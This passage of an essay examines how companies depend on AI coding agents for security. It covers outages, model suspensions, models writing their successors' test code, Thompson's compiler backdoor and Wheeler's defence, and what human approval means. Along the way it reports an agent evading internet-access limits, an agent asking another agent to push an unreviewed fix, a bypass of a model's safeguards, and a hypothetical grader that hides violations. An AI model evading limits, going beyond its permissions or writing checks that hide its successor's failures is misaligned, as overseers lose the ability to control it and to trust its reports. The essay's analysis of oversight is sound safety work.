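- Teams traffic had moved onto the gateway about 15 hours earlier.
- North American traffic reached its daily peak.

When servers began to freeze, the system sent their traffic to healthy servers, as designed, and those froze too. According to Lamanna's account in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, the defect spread through the fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. A safeguard that should have contained the failure didn't work because of a separate problem.

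The response shows that diagnosis can be slow even when experts are present. Microsoft's engineers needed about three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers rather than a surge in traffic, and another 12 hours to begin reversing the faulty change on part of the capacity. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) attributes part of the delay to finding a defect that had gone unnoticed for months. The rest came from the repair. Microsoft's usual methods couldn't quickly undo a change that old, each server needed two restarts, and returning servers froze again under the waiting traffic.

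Internal memos reported by Reuters describe a "fog of war" during Microsoft's outage. According to Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, but diagnostic information was scattered across several systems. Senior people who knew the software well could not see what it was doing. Microsoft now plans to have AI agents help engineers analyse such data, which is a reasonable use of AI and may help them understand an incident as it happens.

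Job cuts could also have weakened Microsoft's response to the outage. Gongloff (2026), in *Microsoft discovers AI can't keep the email going*, writes that the company offered buyouts to 7% of its workforce in May, cut 2% in July and offered buyouts to another 27% in October. He suggests that Microsoft sacrificed a third of its employees to AI, but some of those offered buyouts may have stayed. He also concedes that nobody could yet say whether the missing employees would have shortened the outage.

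One of Microsoft's remedies could make institutional understanding harder to maintain. The company wants urgent security fixes to reach servers worldwide within an hour of detection, after an earlier fix took five to six days. Faster delivery would give attackers less time, but it would also give engineers less time to understand a fix before every server depends on it. Even several weeks of gradual release did not reveal the defect in the July fix.

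### The FAA's ground stop

On November 13, the day after Microsoft's outage began, the FAA halted takeoffs across the United States for nearly five hours after its telecommunications network became unstable at 17 of its 22 main air traffic control centres. Here too, the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the next day that there was no evidence of any AI-related issue (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*).

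Bedford gave Congress a fuller account on December 1, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. On October 21, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried and failed to install a new device in El Dorado, Arkansas, and work stopped. He tried again on November 13, without knowing that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. When the device didn't configure itself properly, he forced the installation through. This sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line, which spread across the network.

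If the technician had known about the fault, he would presumably have repaired the line first. The failed attempt three weeks earlier was a warning, but evidently nobody found the fault and told him. The organisation had lost institutional understanding even though it was doing the work by hand.

L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre had made worse. It had missed the incompatibility despite years of analysis and testing. Both explanations can be true, since a forced installation could have exposed the problem. But WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) adds that L3Harris hadn't explained why one device caused so much trouble when 68 others of the same model were already running. As with Microsoft's July fix, a good record under normal conditions had been weak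 evidence of how the system would behave under unusual ones.

Neither failure is evidence that AI-written code caused the outages. Both show that conventionally built systems can surprise the people who run them, but they can't show whether those people would have done better or worse if agents had built everything.

The FAA's network was stable again long before anyone could explain the failure. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* describes how L3Harris blocked traffic from the two sites it suspected, El Dorado and a radar facility in Amarillo, Texas. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. They could do this without knowing the exact cause, but they had to know which sites the traffic was coming from and which functions the network could do without. Such measures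 might not work for as long against an attacker, because someone who loses one way into a network can look for another.

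## Depending on the AI system that is being built

An organisation depends on an AI system for its security if it could no longer repair and check its security-critical code once the AI became unavailable or people stopped trusting it.

Losing access to a model is usually easier to handle than discovering that it has been making the same mistake for months. Another model may be able to take over in the first case, but in the second, engineers also have to examine the code the model has already written and approved. The team of ten engineers described earlier can carefully read 4,000 lines a day, while agents produce 24,000. In a month with 20 working days, agents would produce 480,000 lines, which would take the team 120 working days to read. If the team knew which tenth of the code was security-critical, it could read that part in 12 working days.

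### Speed, repair and verification

Sometimes engineers who depend on an AI system would only work more slowly without it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Without Claude, this would normally have taken two to three days.

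Without AI, other repairs might not happen at all. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Clinton gives a similar account of security work. A security chief used to ask every department to lend engineers for several quarters to remove a flaw that ran through a company's whole codebase. Claude now makes such changes, which can involve tens of thousands of lines, in days.

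During an attack, a delay can do as much harm as not repairing the code at all. At one file a second, the thief in the document store could take 172,800 files in two days. A company that could repair its code without AI in two days would pass the test for most bugs but fail it for this one, unless it was willing to shut down the site.

Depending on AI for verification is harder to notice because nothing stops working. An engineer could add the ownership check to the download function by hand but, without an AI reviewer, still not know which of the site's other functions lack one.

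| The organisation depends on AI for | What happens without the AI | An exercise that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | People do the same work more slowly | Time a routine fix with the AI switched off |
| Repair | People can't fix a serious flaw before it does great harm | Plant a flaw in a copy of the system and ask engineers to remove it |
| Verification | People can't tell whether the code is secure | Ask engineers to accept or reject a change without any AI's opinion |

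### Outages and the Fable 5 suspension

If an AI provider's service failed for as long as Microsoft's email did in November 2026, its customers would lose their coding agents for nearly a day. Most programming can wait that long, but responding to an attack can't. Anthropic also uses Claude to investigate alerts, so a failure that takes Claude offline could leave the company without its investigator. Anthropic could prepare for this by running the agent on separate computers, or by having people keep practising reading the logs. Clinton doesn't mention either precaution.

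Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order on June 12 barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

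The suspension was a mild test of dependence, because few customers could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept working. But some companies may have been using Fable 5 without choosing it, because their software automatically adopts the newest model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) therefore advised customers to check which model their internal tools called and which model took over if that one failed.

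The reason for the order matters more for security work than the length of the suspension. The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws, a request defenders make every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the restored model has a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. A company that planned to use Fable 5 for emergency repairs might get an older model's answer even while Fable 5 was available. The loss was probably small, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities.

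The order explicitly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that one prominent researcher was exempt because he held a green card, which grants permanent US residence. Anthropic hadn't commented on its foreign employees' access when Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* appeared. Staff messages quoted in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* are about the reasons for the order and what to tell clients, not about interrupted coding. Some engineers probably lost access to the newest models, but they could still use Anthropic's other models, and these accounts don't show that the loss slowed their work.

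### When a supplier or developer stops a model

Suppliers can also end access by choice. Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on November 12. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it doubted SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Cursor's users would have 76 days to prepare, the longest notice the contract allowed, but would get no new OpenAI models during that time.

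The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026) and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2 (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). Most users could have coped without it. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*), and developers could have kept using them in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Some teams, however, may have used only OpenAI's models.

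Two earlier cut-offs did happen. AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts that Anthropic restricted Claude access for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access after discovering that OpenAI employees were using Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch. This left an AI developer's staff without Claude, though they still had their own company's models.

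In September 2026 OpenAI paused much of its work with its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a limit on internet access. The pause included "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Coding agents use tools, so on a literal reading OpenAI's engineers couldn't use their best ones during the pause. They could still use less capable models, and the wording alone doesn't establish how much of their work stopped.

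OpenAI's pause is the only one of these cases in which a developer stopped using models because of how they had behaved. If OpenAI had reason to distrust the models, it also had reason to recheck security-critical code they had already written, which is much more work than switching to another model. None of the cases forced a company to work without AI altogether, so they are weak evidence about whether any company still could.

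### A model that writes its successor's tests

Depending on AI is more difficult for AI companies, because their models write software that the companies use to train, contain and monitor later models. A mistake in that software could lead a company to misjudge its next model.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests to see whether a new model deletes files it was told to keep. The current model writes the program that counts the violations, and it treats any test that times out as a pass. If the new model deletes files in ten tests and another 40 time out, the program reports a violation rate of 1%. The true rate could be as high as 5%, because the new model may have deleted files in the unfinished tests. Another copy of the current model then reviews the program and accepts it, because it makes the same assumption about unfinished tests.

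The example illustrates a general argument about circularity:

1. The current model writes and checks the code used to train, contain and monitor its successor.
2. A systematic flaw in the current model could enter that code.
3. No check on the code is independent of the model.
4. The evidence that the successor is safe therefore rests on the kind of system whose safety is in question.

Each model helps to assess the next one, which forms a chain rather than a circle, but models also help to assess themselves. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by a Claude model.

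In another study, Claude judged whether a human researcher or a Claude model had proposed the better next step. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone off course, and its best model won 64% of the comparisons. To check for bias, the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20%. Claude evidently doesn't always favour proposals from Claude models. But a judge with no general bias could still overlook a particular kind of mistake that it also makes.

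### Thompson's compiler

The worry that a tool could corrupt its own replacement is much older than coding agents. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained it in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, which translates human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it compiles, so they use the old version to build the new one.

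Thompson's attack works like this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker adds a second instruction. Whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it puts both instructions into the new executable.
3. The attacker builds the compiler once from this source and then restores the original source.

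Anyone who now reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. But the compiler's executable still contains both instructions, so it adds the secret password to every login program it compiles and copies the instructions into every new compiler. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, can't protect against this attack.

### Wheeler's second compiler

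David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a way to detect such a back door, which he set out in full in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). It requires a second compiler from a different origin. If A is the suspect compiler and T is the second one, the procedure is:

```text
stage 1 = A's source, compiled with T
stage 2 = A's source, compiled with stage 1
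test:     is stage 2 identical to A's executable?
```

Stage 1 won't match A's executable, because T translates source code differently than A does. But if A has not been tampered with, the two programs are translations of the same source and should behave identically. When stage 1 compiles that source, the output, stage 2, should therefore be an exact copy of A. If A contains Thompson's back door, stage 2 will lack it and will differ from A.

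T can have other flaws, as long as it doesn't have the same back door. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and also used it to detect a deliberately corrupted compiler. A match proves only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone still has to check the source.

### Where a model differs from a compiler

In one respect, AI developers have an easier problem than Thompson's, because his back door leaves no trace in the source code, whereas an agent's mistake is in code that people can read. Anyone who read the counting program could see that it treats unfinished tests as passes, but this only helps if someone reads it.

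The model is harder to check than a compiler. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no source code specifies what they should be. Even a flawless training program can produce a model that behaves badly, because the model also learns from the data.

Wheeler's comparison doesn't apply directly either. A compiler should always give the same output for the same source, so any difference is suspicious. But two good models asked to write a counting program will produce different code, and even the same model may vary between attempts, so a mismatch isn't a sign of a flaw.

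A developer can compare the results of two programs instead of reading the code. If a different model writes a second counting program and both programs process the same 1,000 records, the first will report 990 passes, while the second might report 950 passes and 40 unfinished tests. The developer would then know to check those 40 tests. This is only a partial answer, because both models may treat unfinished tests as passes. Wheeler needed a compiler without one specific back door, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

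Thompson also designed his back door to copy itself exactly. An ordinary flaw in a model has no such mechanism, so it may fade over several generations instead of spreading.

### Whether flaws would build up

Anthropic warns that misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, is rare in today's models but could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. The warning concerns a future in which AI systems design and train their successors by themselves, which Anthropic says they can't yet do.

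A simple model with invented numbers shows when flaws in the code would compound. Suppose each generation of agents adds ten new flaws to the developer's code, and reviewers then remove 40% of all the flaws present. If the old flaws don't spread, the number left after each review will settle at 15. But Sun and colleagues showed that agents copy existing code. If each old flaw also produces one copy per generation, the total will grow without limit. If reviewers remove 60% instead of 40%, it will settle at 20.

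In general, the number of flaws keeps growing if

```text
(1 − share removed) × (1 + copies per old flaw)  >  1
```

The share of flaws removed has to be considered separately for each kind of flaw. If reviewers catch 60% of flaws overall but never notice when a counting program ignores unfinished tests, even occasional copying will make that mistake more common. Anthropic's method of teaching its agents has a similar limit. When an agent discovers a new kind of bug, the company updates its coding agents' instructions so that they avoid it in future. This should steadily reduce the flaws that agents can recognise, but not those that neither agents nor people notice.

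### Whether any check is independent

The first premise of the circularity argument is probably true of much of the code at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of what engineers merge. But the company doesn't publish separate figures for its training, containment and monitoring software. Clinton writes that entire codebases require strict human approval but doesn't name them. They may include the code that the argument is about.

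Claude has also begun to do safety research. In a study published in April 2026, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric.

Some checks are independent of the model. Human approval is independent if the person examines the code or its results, but much less so if the person relies on Claude's summary of the change. A human check worked when Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent to push a fix. The incident-response agent had needed only permission to post in company channels to make the request.

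The attempt followed a model upgrade, so the earlier model's good behaviour had been a poor guide to what the same job and permissions would allow. Clinton concluded that limits should be based on what an agent can reach and do, not on its instructions or on beliefs about the model's capabilities. The human review gate didn't depend on the new model behaving like the old one. There is no sign that the fix itself was harmful, and one caught request isn't enough to tell how many others got through.

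Deterministic tools, which apply fixed rules, don't share a model's habits of judgement. If an agent writes code that tries to contact a forbidden address, a network filter will block the connection whatever the agent's reasons. A program could also reject any result in which the passes and violations don't add up to the number of completed tests. But somebody has to think of that rule, and a tool loses some of its independence if the model it checks also writes its rules or settings.

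An older model can check a newer one without having learned the newer model's particular mistakes, but it is usually less capable and may share mistakes that the newer model inherited. Models from rival companies differ more. Anthropic used several of them during the Fable 5 dispute and found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, which supported its case that the bypass hadn't exposed any unique ability. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result.

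Commercial terms can restrict the use of a rival's model. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems, according to AI Central. A competitor that wanted Claude to review its training code might have to show that code review doesn't count as building such a system. Models with openly available weights would reduce this problem, and because a developer can run them on its own computers, no vendor could suddenly cut off access.

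Outside evaluators give the strongest reason to reject the premise. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had government bodies, private organisations and its own teams spend thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a technique that the filters didn't block. Anthropic considers it minor but changed the safeguards in response. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the old and new versions and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

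But these outsiders tested the safeguards on a finished product, not the code that trained the model or counted its test results. They could miss a mistake in the counting program, although an evaluator that ran its own file-deletion tests might notice that the violation rate was above 1%.

The circularity argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. Evidence of a new model's safety may depend heavily on earlier models wherever people and outside evaluators don't look, but it doesn't depend on them entirely. The dependence is greater when less of the training and monitoring code is independently checked, and Anthropic hasn't published how much is.

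### Engineers who lose track

Independent checks also require people who understand the work well enough to perform them. One Anthropic employee feels that nothing they do matters on days when everything works, and wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another described how colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help running a script, which made them more aware of each other. Asking Claude is faster, but it replaces those conversations.

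These are individual remarks from May 2026 that Anthropic chose to publish, so they can't show how common the experience is. Engineers also lost track of complicated systems before AI. Still, in the first remark an employee describes a situation that fails the dependence test, because someone who doesn't know what they have been working on can't readily repair it without help.

Anthropic has also assigned more people to security. In the month before Fable 5's release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by transferring staff from other teams. In August 2026 it moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These moves left fewer people for other projects, and Anthropic already had more ideas than it could pursue. They suggest that the company doesn't expect Claude to handle this work alone.

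What the engineers do matters more than how many there are. If they learn how the monitoring software works and practise repairing it without Claude, Anthropic will depend on Claude less. If they mainly direct more Claude agents, they may make the software more secure but leave Anthropic just as dependent on Claude.

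## Human approval and accountability

A company whose AI systems write and check most of its code can still require a named person to approve every change. How much this helps security depends on what that approval means.

### Four meanings of a signature

Suppose an agent proposes the backup exception that later exposed the document store, in which the download function skips the ownership check for any request labelled "backup". An engineer clicks "approve". She could mean any of four things:

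- "I read this." She looked at every changed line.
- "I understand it." She can explain what the change does, including what happens if a customer adds the label to a request.
- "I accept the risk." She knows the exception is a weakness and has decided that the backups are worth it.
- "I will answer for it." If a thief uses the exception, she will have to explain her decision and may lose her job.

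Understanding a change improves security the most, because an engineer who realises that customers can add the label will reject the change. Engineers usually gain that understanding by reading, but in the Zurich experiments people often missed a flaw as they read when they weren't thinking about security. A company can easily test understanding by asking the approver to write one sentence on how an attacker might use the change.

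Having a person accept a risk helps only if they know about it and are free to refuse. The engineer might allow the exception for a week while an agent gives the backup program its own secret key. If nobody has told her about the weakness, her signature doesn't mean that she accepted the risk.

Holding engineers accountable for the changes they approve helps catch flaws only if it changes how they review. An engineer who expects to be blamed may read more carefully or send back a change she can't follow, but this takes time. When ten engineers share 24,000 new lines a day, each must approve 2,400 but can carefully read only 400. Harsher penalties wouldn't give them more time, so for most of those lines, approval only determines who is blamed if something goes wrong.

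The approve button on a pull request normally records a name and a time, but not what the person meant by approving. Companies could easily add that to the record.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

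One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

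Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation when other people had designed the instruments and set the conditions.

The person blamed can also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly.

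An engineer who approves agents' code is in a similar position if her employer chooses the agents, the deadlines and the volume of work, and she decides only whether to approve the code. To judge whether blaming her is fair, one can ask whether she could have seen the danger, had time to look, and could have refused without being punished. If an AI reviewer had warned her about the backup exception and she ignored the warning despite having time to look into it, she deserves a good share of the blame.

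Misplaced blame is unfair, and it is also a security problem. If a company dismisses the engineer and changes nothing else, the next approver will have the same 2,400 lines to review.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. NDTV gives figures for two of them, from internal documents that Business Insider described. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. On March 5, the company lost another 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without using the formal documentation and approval process.

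Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, devoted part of a weekly meeting to the outages. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and acknowledged that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were incomplete. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

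The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune that there was no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*), and said in its public reply that reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

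Amazon temporarily tightened its checks on about 335 of its most important retail systems, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. NDTV reports that two people had to review each change before an engineer could make it. These rules are consistent with Amazon's denial if they applied to every change in those systems, whether or not AI had helped with it.

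The briefing and Amazon's reply could both be accurate, because an engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then types the code has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. Amazon also said the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the bad advice, although a colleague who had read the same old wiki page might have given the same answer. The line may have been deleted because it was wrong or because someone regretted the admission.

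Amazon has published no data that would let outsiders analyse the causes of its outages, as The Register noted in an article excerpted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Outsiders therefore can't determine whether AI coding caused them, and the case can't prove that AI makes outages more common. It also can't show whether senior sign-off works, because nobody outside Amazon knows whether the sign-off rule ever existed, and it concerns lost orders rather than vulnerabilities.

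One Amazon outage shows how little a human in the loop may add. By Amazon's own account, a person passed the AI tool's error on to the live system. A second, costlier outage is better evidence for formal approval, because the change that caused it had skipped that process. A reviewer might still have missed the fault.

Amazon's explanation only partly fits Elish's idea, because the company blamed both "an engineering team user error" and its own systems for letting the error spread. After an earlier incident in its cloud business involving Kiro, an AI coding tool, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about that business, objected that such reviews need the people Amazon had been laying off. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025. If the remaining reviewers got no extra time, the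 rule may mostly have increased the number of people who could be blamed for a failure.

### Building risk tiers

Amazon's temporary rules applied to systems whose failure would hurt customers. This is a more useful criterion than whether AI wrote the code, and a company can apply it to all of its software in four steps.

1. *Classify the code by possible harm.* For each part, the team asks what an outsider could read, change or stop if it failed. Amount matters too, since a flaw that exposes one customer's file is less serious than one that exposes the whole store.
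2. *Set the checks for each tier.* The document website might use the tiers in the table below.
3. *Handle changes that cross tiers.* A change takes the highest tier of anything it could affect, including code in files that it doesn't touch. If an agent puts a new page colour and a new login rule in one pull request, the team should send it back and ask for two.
4. *Sample the automatic approvals.* People read some of the changes that no person approved. They look for flaws, and they also ask whether each change was in the right tier.

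| Tier | Examples | Checks before merging |
|---|---|---|
| High | Login, ownership checks, storage settings | Tests, several AI reviewers, and a person who can explain how an attacker might use the change |
| Middle | Search page, preview images | Tests and AI reviewers, with people reading one change in five |
| Low | Page colours, help text | Tests and one AI reviewer, with people reading one change in fifty |

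Anthropic's process has most of these elements. Clinton adds that the company logs every automatic approval with the signals and reasoning behind it. Someone who samples an approval can therefore learn more than they would from the code alone, including whether the agent noticed that a permission was involved.

Random sampling is a slow way to find changes that were put in the wrong tier. Suppose 1,000 changes a week get automatic approval in the website's low tier, and two of them alter a permission rule. Someone who reads a random one in fifty will find such a change about once every 25 weeks. Weighting the sample towards riskier changes helps if the signs of risk are visible, but a misclassified change often looks safe.

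### A badge that opens every file

Support staff sometimes need to open a customer's file, so suppose the download function lets them past the ownership check:

```python
    if record.owner_id != current_user.id and not is_staff(current_user):
        abort(404)
```

The function `is_staff` sits in a file of display code, because its original job was to put a "staff" badge beside people's names. Later, the company's partner firms ask for the badge too. An agent replaces one line, shown here with a minus sign, with another:

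```diff
 def is_staff(user):
-    return user.company == "us"
+    return user.company == "us" or user.is_partner
```

The pull request has the title "Show badge for partners". The badges appear correctly, and every partner can now download Bob's tax return.

A system that assigns tiers by folder would put this change in the low tier and approve it automatically. An engineer might well approve it too, since the new line does what the title describes. She could truthfully say "I read this", but she wouldn't have understood the change unless she had looked up where else the website uses `is_staff`.

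Software can do that search before assigning a tier. It lists everything that calls the changed function, finds the download function and moves the change to the high tier. Agents are good at this kind of tracing. The company can also run its tests of security rules on every change. Clinton writes that such tests also trigger additional manual reviews at Anthropic. For the website, somebody would have to think of a test that logs in as a partner and requests Bob's file.

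Tracing enlarges the high tier if many functions share code with the permission system. If that tier reached a fifth of the new code, it would hold 4,800 lines a day, more than the ten engineers can carefully read. It would be better to give the badge and the permission separate functions, because later changes to the badge could then safely stay in the low tier.

### What the rules demand

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the whole contribution. AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line that accompanies each change. That line certifies that the contributor has the legal right to submit the code, not that the code is safe. Another page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand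 their entire submission and be ready to respond to reviewers' comments.

The policy also requires evidence. An assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to build a demonstration of it, write a fix, test the fix and state what it couldn't test. It must never send the report itself. But nobody can easily tell whether a submitter has read the code. Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to write the policy down, didn't commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

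The Linux kernel project has also reduced what it records about the AI. Contributors originally had to name the agent and model version in an "Assisted-by" line. In July, a patch in the kernel mailing list's *coding-assistants* (2026) thread replaced both with "LLM". If a model were later found to repeat a dangerous mistake, maintainers couldn't use that line to find the code the model had helped write.

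PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, requires a review of custom software before release. Version 4 allows the review to be manual, automated or both. If a company chooses manual review, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the result. The standard also requires documented approval for changes to live systems. A company could therefore automate the whole review and have a manager approve changes without reading them. The standard leaves open whether an engineer who asked an AI agent to write the code counts as its author. Agarwal and colleagues found that this engineer is often the only person who examines the code.

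The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and most of their other duties begin on December 11, 2027. They must assess a product's security risks, test and review its security regularly, and keep technical documentation. They must also sign a declaration that makes them responsible for the product's compliance, but the law does not require a person to read the code.

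Aviation has the most developed rules for trusting a tool. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a tool needs qualification if developers use it to skip, reduce or automate a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 sets out the evidence required for each of the five qualification levels, the strictest of which applies to tools that could put an error into the most critical software. An agent that drafts code needs no qualification if developers then verify the code as usual, but an AI reviewer that replaced their verification would. DO-330 dates from 2011 and doesn't mention language models. Developers must also assess the effect of each change to a qualified tool, so it would be hard to keep a model qualified if its maker upgraded it every few months.

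| Rule | Must a person read the code? | Evidence it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel policy | Yes, the submitter | A demonstration and a tested fix for bugs that AI finds | How to confirm that the submitter read the code |
| PCI DSS | Only if the company chooses manual review | A review before release, and tests of each change | Who counts as the author of an agent's code |
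| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Risk assessment, security tests and documentation | Who or what reviews the code |
| DO-330 | No | Proof that a tool is fit for the step it replaces | How to qualify a language model |

Companies that keep human review because they work in a regulated industry may be doing more than the rules require. The Linux kernel's volunteers have the strictest rule about reading code, but they have the least ability to enforce it. DO-330 comes closest to addressing the main question about AI reviewers, which is how to establish that a tool does the job it has taken over.

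### Whether approval should be mandatory

Supporters of mandatory human approval want a person to be able to stop a bad change. At Anthropic, a human approval step stopped a fix that one agent had asked another to push, although nobody had written a rule for such a request. A person can also refuse a change for reasons that no test covers, such as a feeling that partners shouldn't count as staff.

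StrongDM makes security software under rules that ban human review of the code. Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if code that no human had seen caused a failure in software like this. It could be the engineers who designed the process, the AI provider or the company that sold the product. Software contracts don't help much, because vendors still use the disclaimers they wrote when people reviewed the code. A vendor could instead offer a warranty based on how thoroughly it had tested the product, but insurers have no category for software made this way.

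Requiring an engineer to sign off on AI-written code would create accountability in name only. If she hasn't read the code, her signature doesn't help the company learn why it failed, and a customer who has lost money needs compensation from the company rather than from her. The Cyber Resilience Act makes the manufacturer responsible regardless of who or what wrote the code, which is a better arrangement. Within the company, the executive who decides how many changes each engineer must approve has more control over the risk than the engineer does.

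Opponents of mandatory approval argue that it becomes a formality that hides the lack of checking. Customers and managers who hear that a person approves every change may assume that people read the code, and managers may then spend less on other checks. An automatic approval marked "no person read this" would at least show them which changes lack that protection.

A company can test whether its approvals are a formality by planting flaws. Over several months, it could add 50 harmless copies of dangerous changes, such as the partner badge, to the approval queue and block them from the live site. If the approvers stop none of them, the company can be about 95% confident that they catch fewer than 6% of such changes, because approvers with a 6% catch rate would miss all 50 only about one time in twenty. If they stop half, their review is useful. Anthropic already tests its new AI reviewers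 this way.

Mandatory approval is probably not worth requiring for low-tier changes, since it takes attention away from code where a careful reader could prevent real harm. For login, permission and encryption code, a company should keep mandatory approval and give the approver enough time to understand the change and the authority to refuse it. By signing, the approver should then confirm that they have read and understood the code, so that they aren't held accountable for something they had no chance to check.
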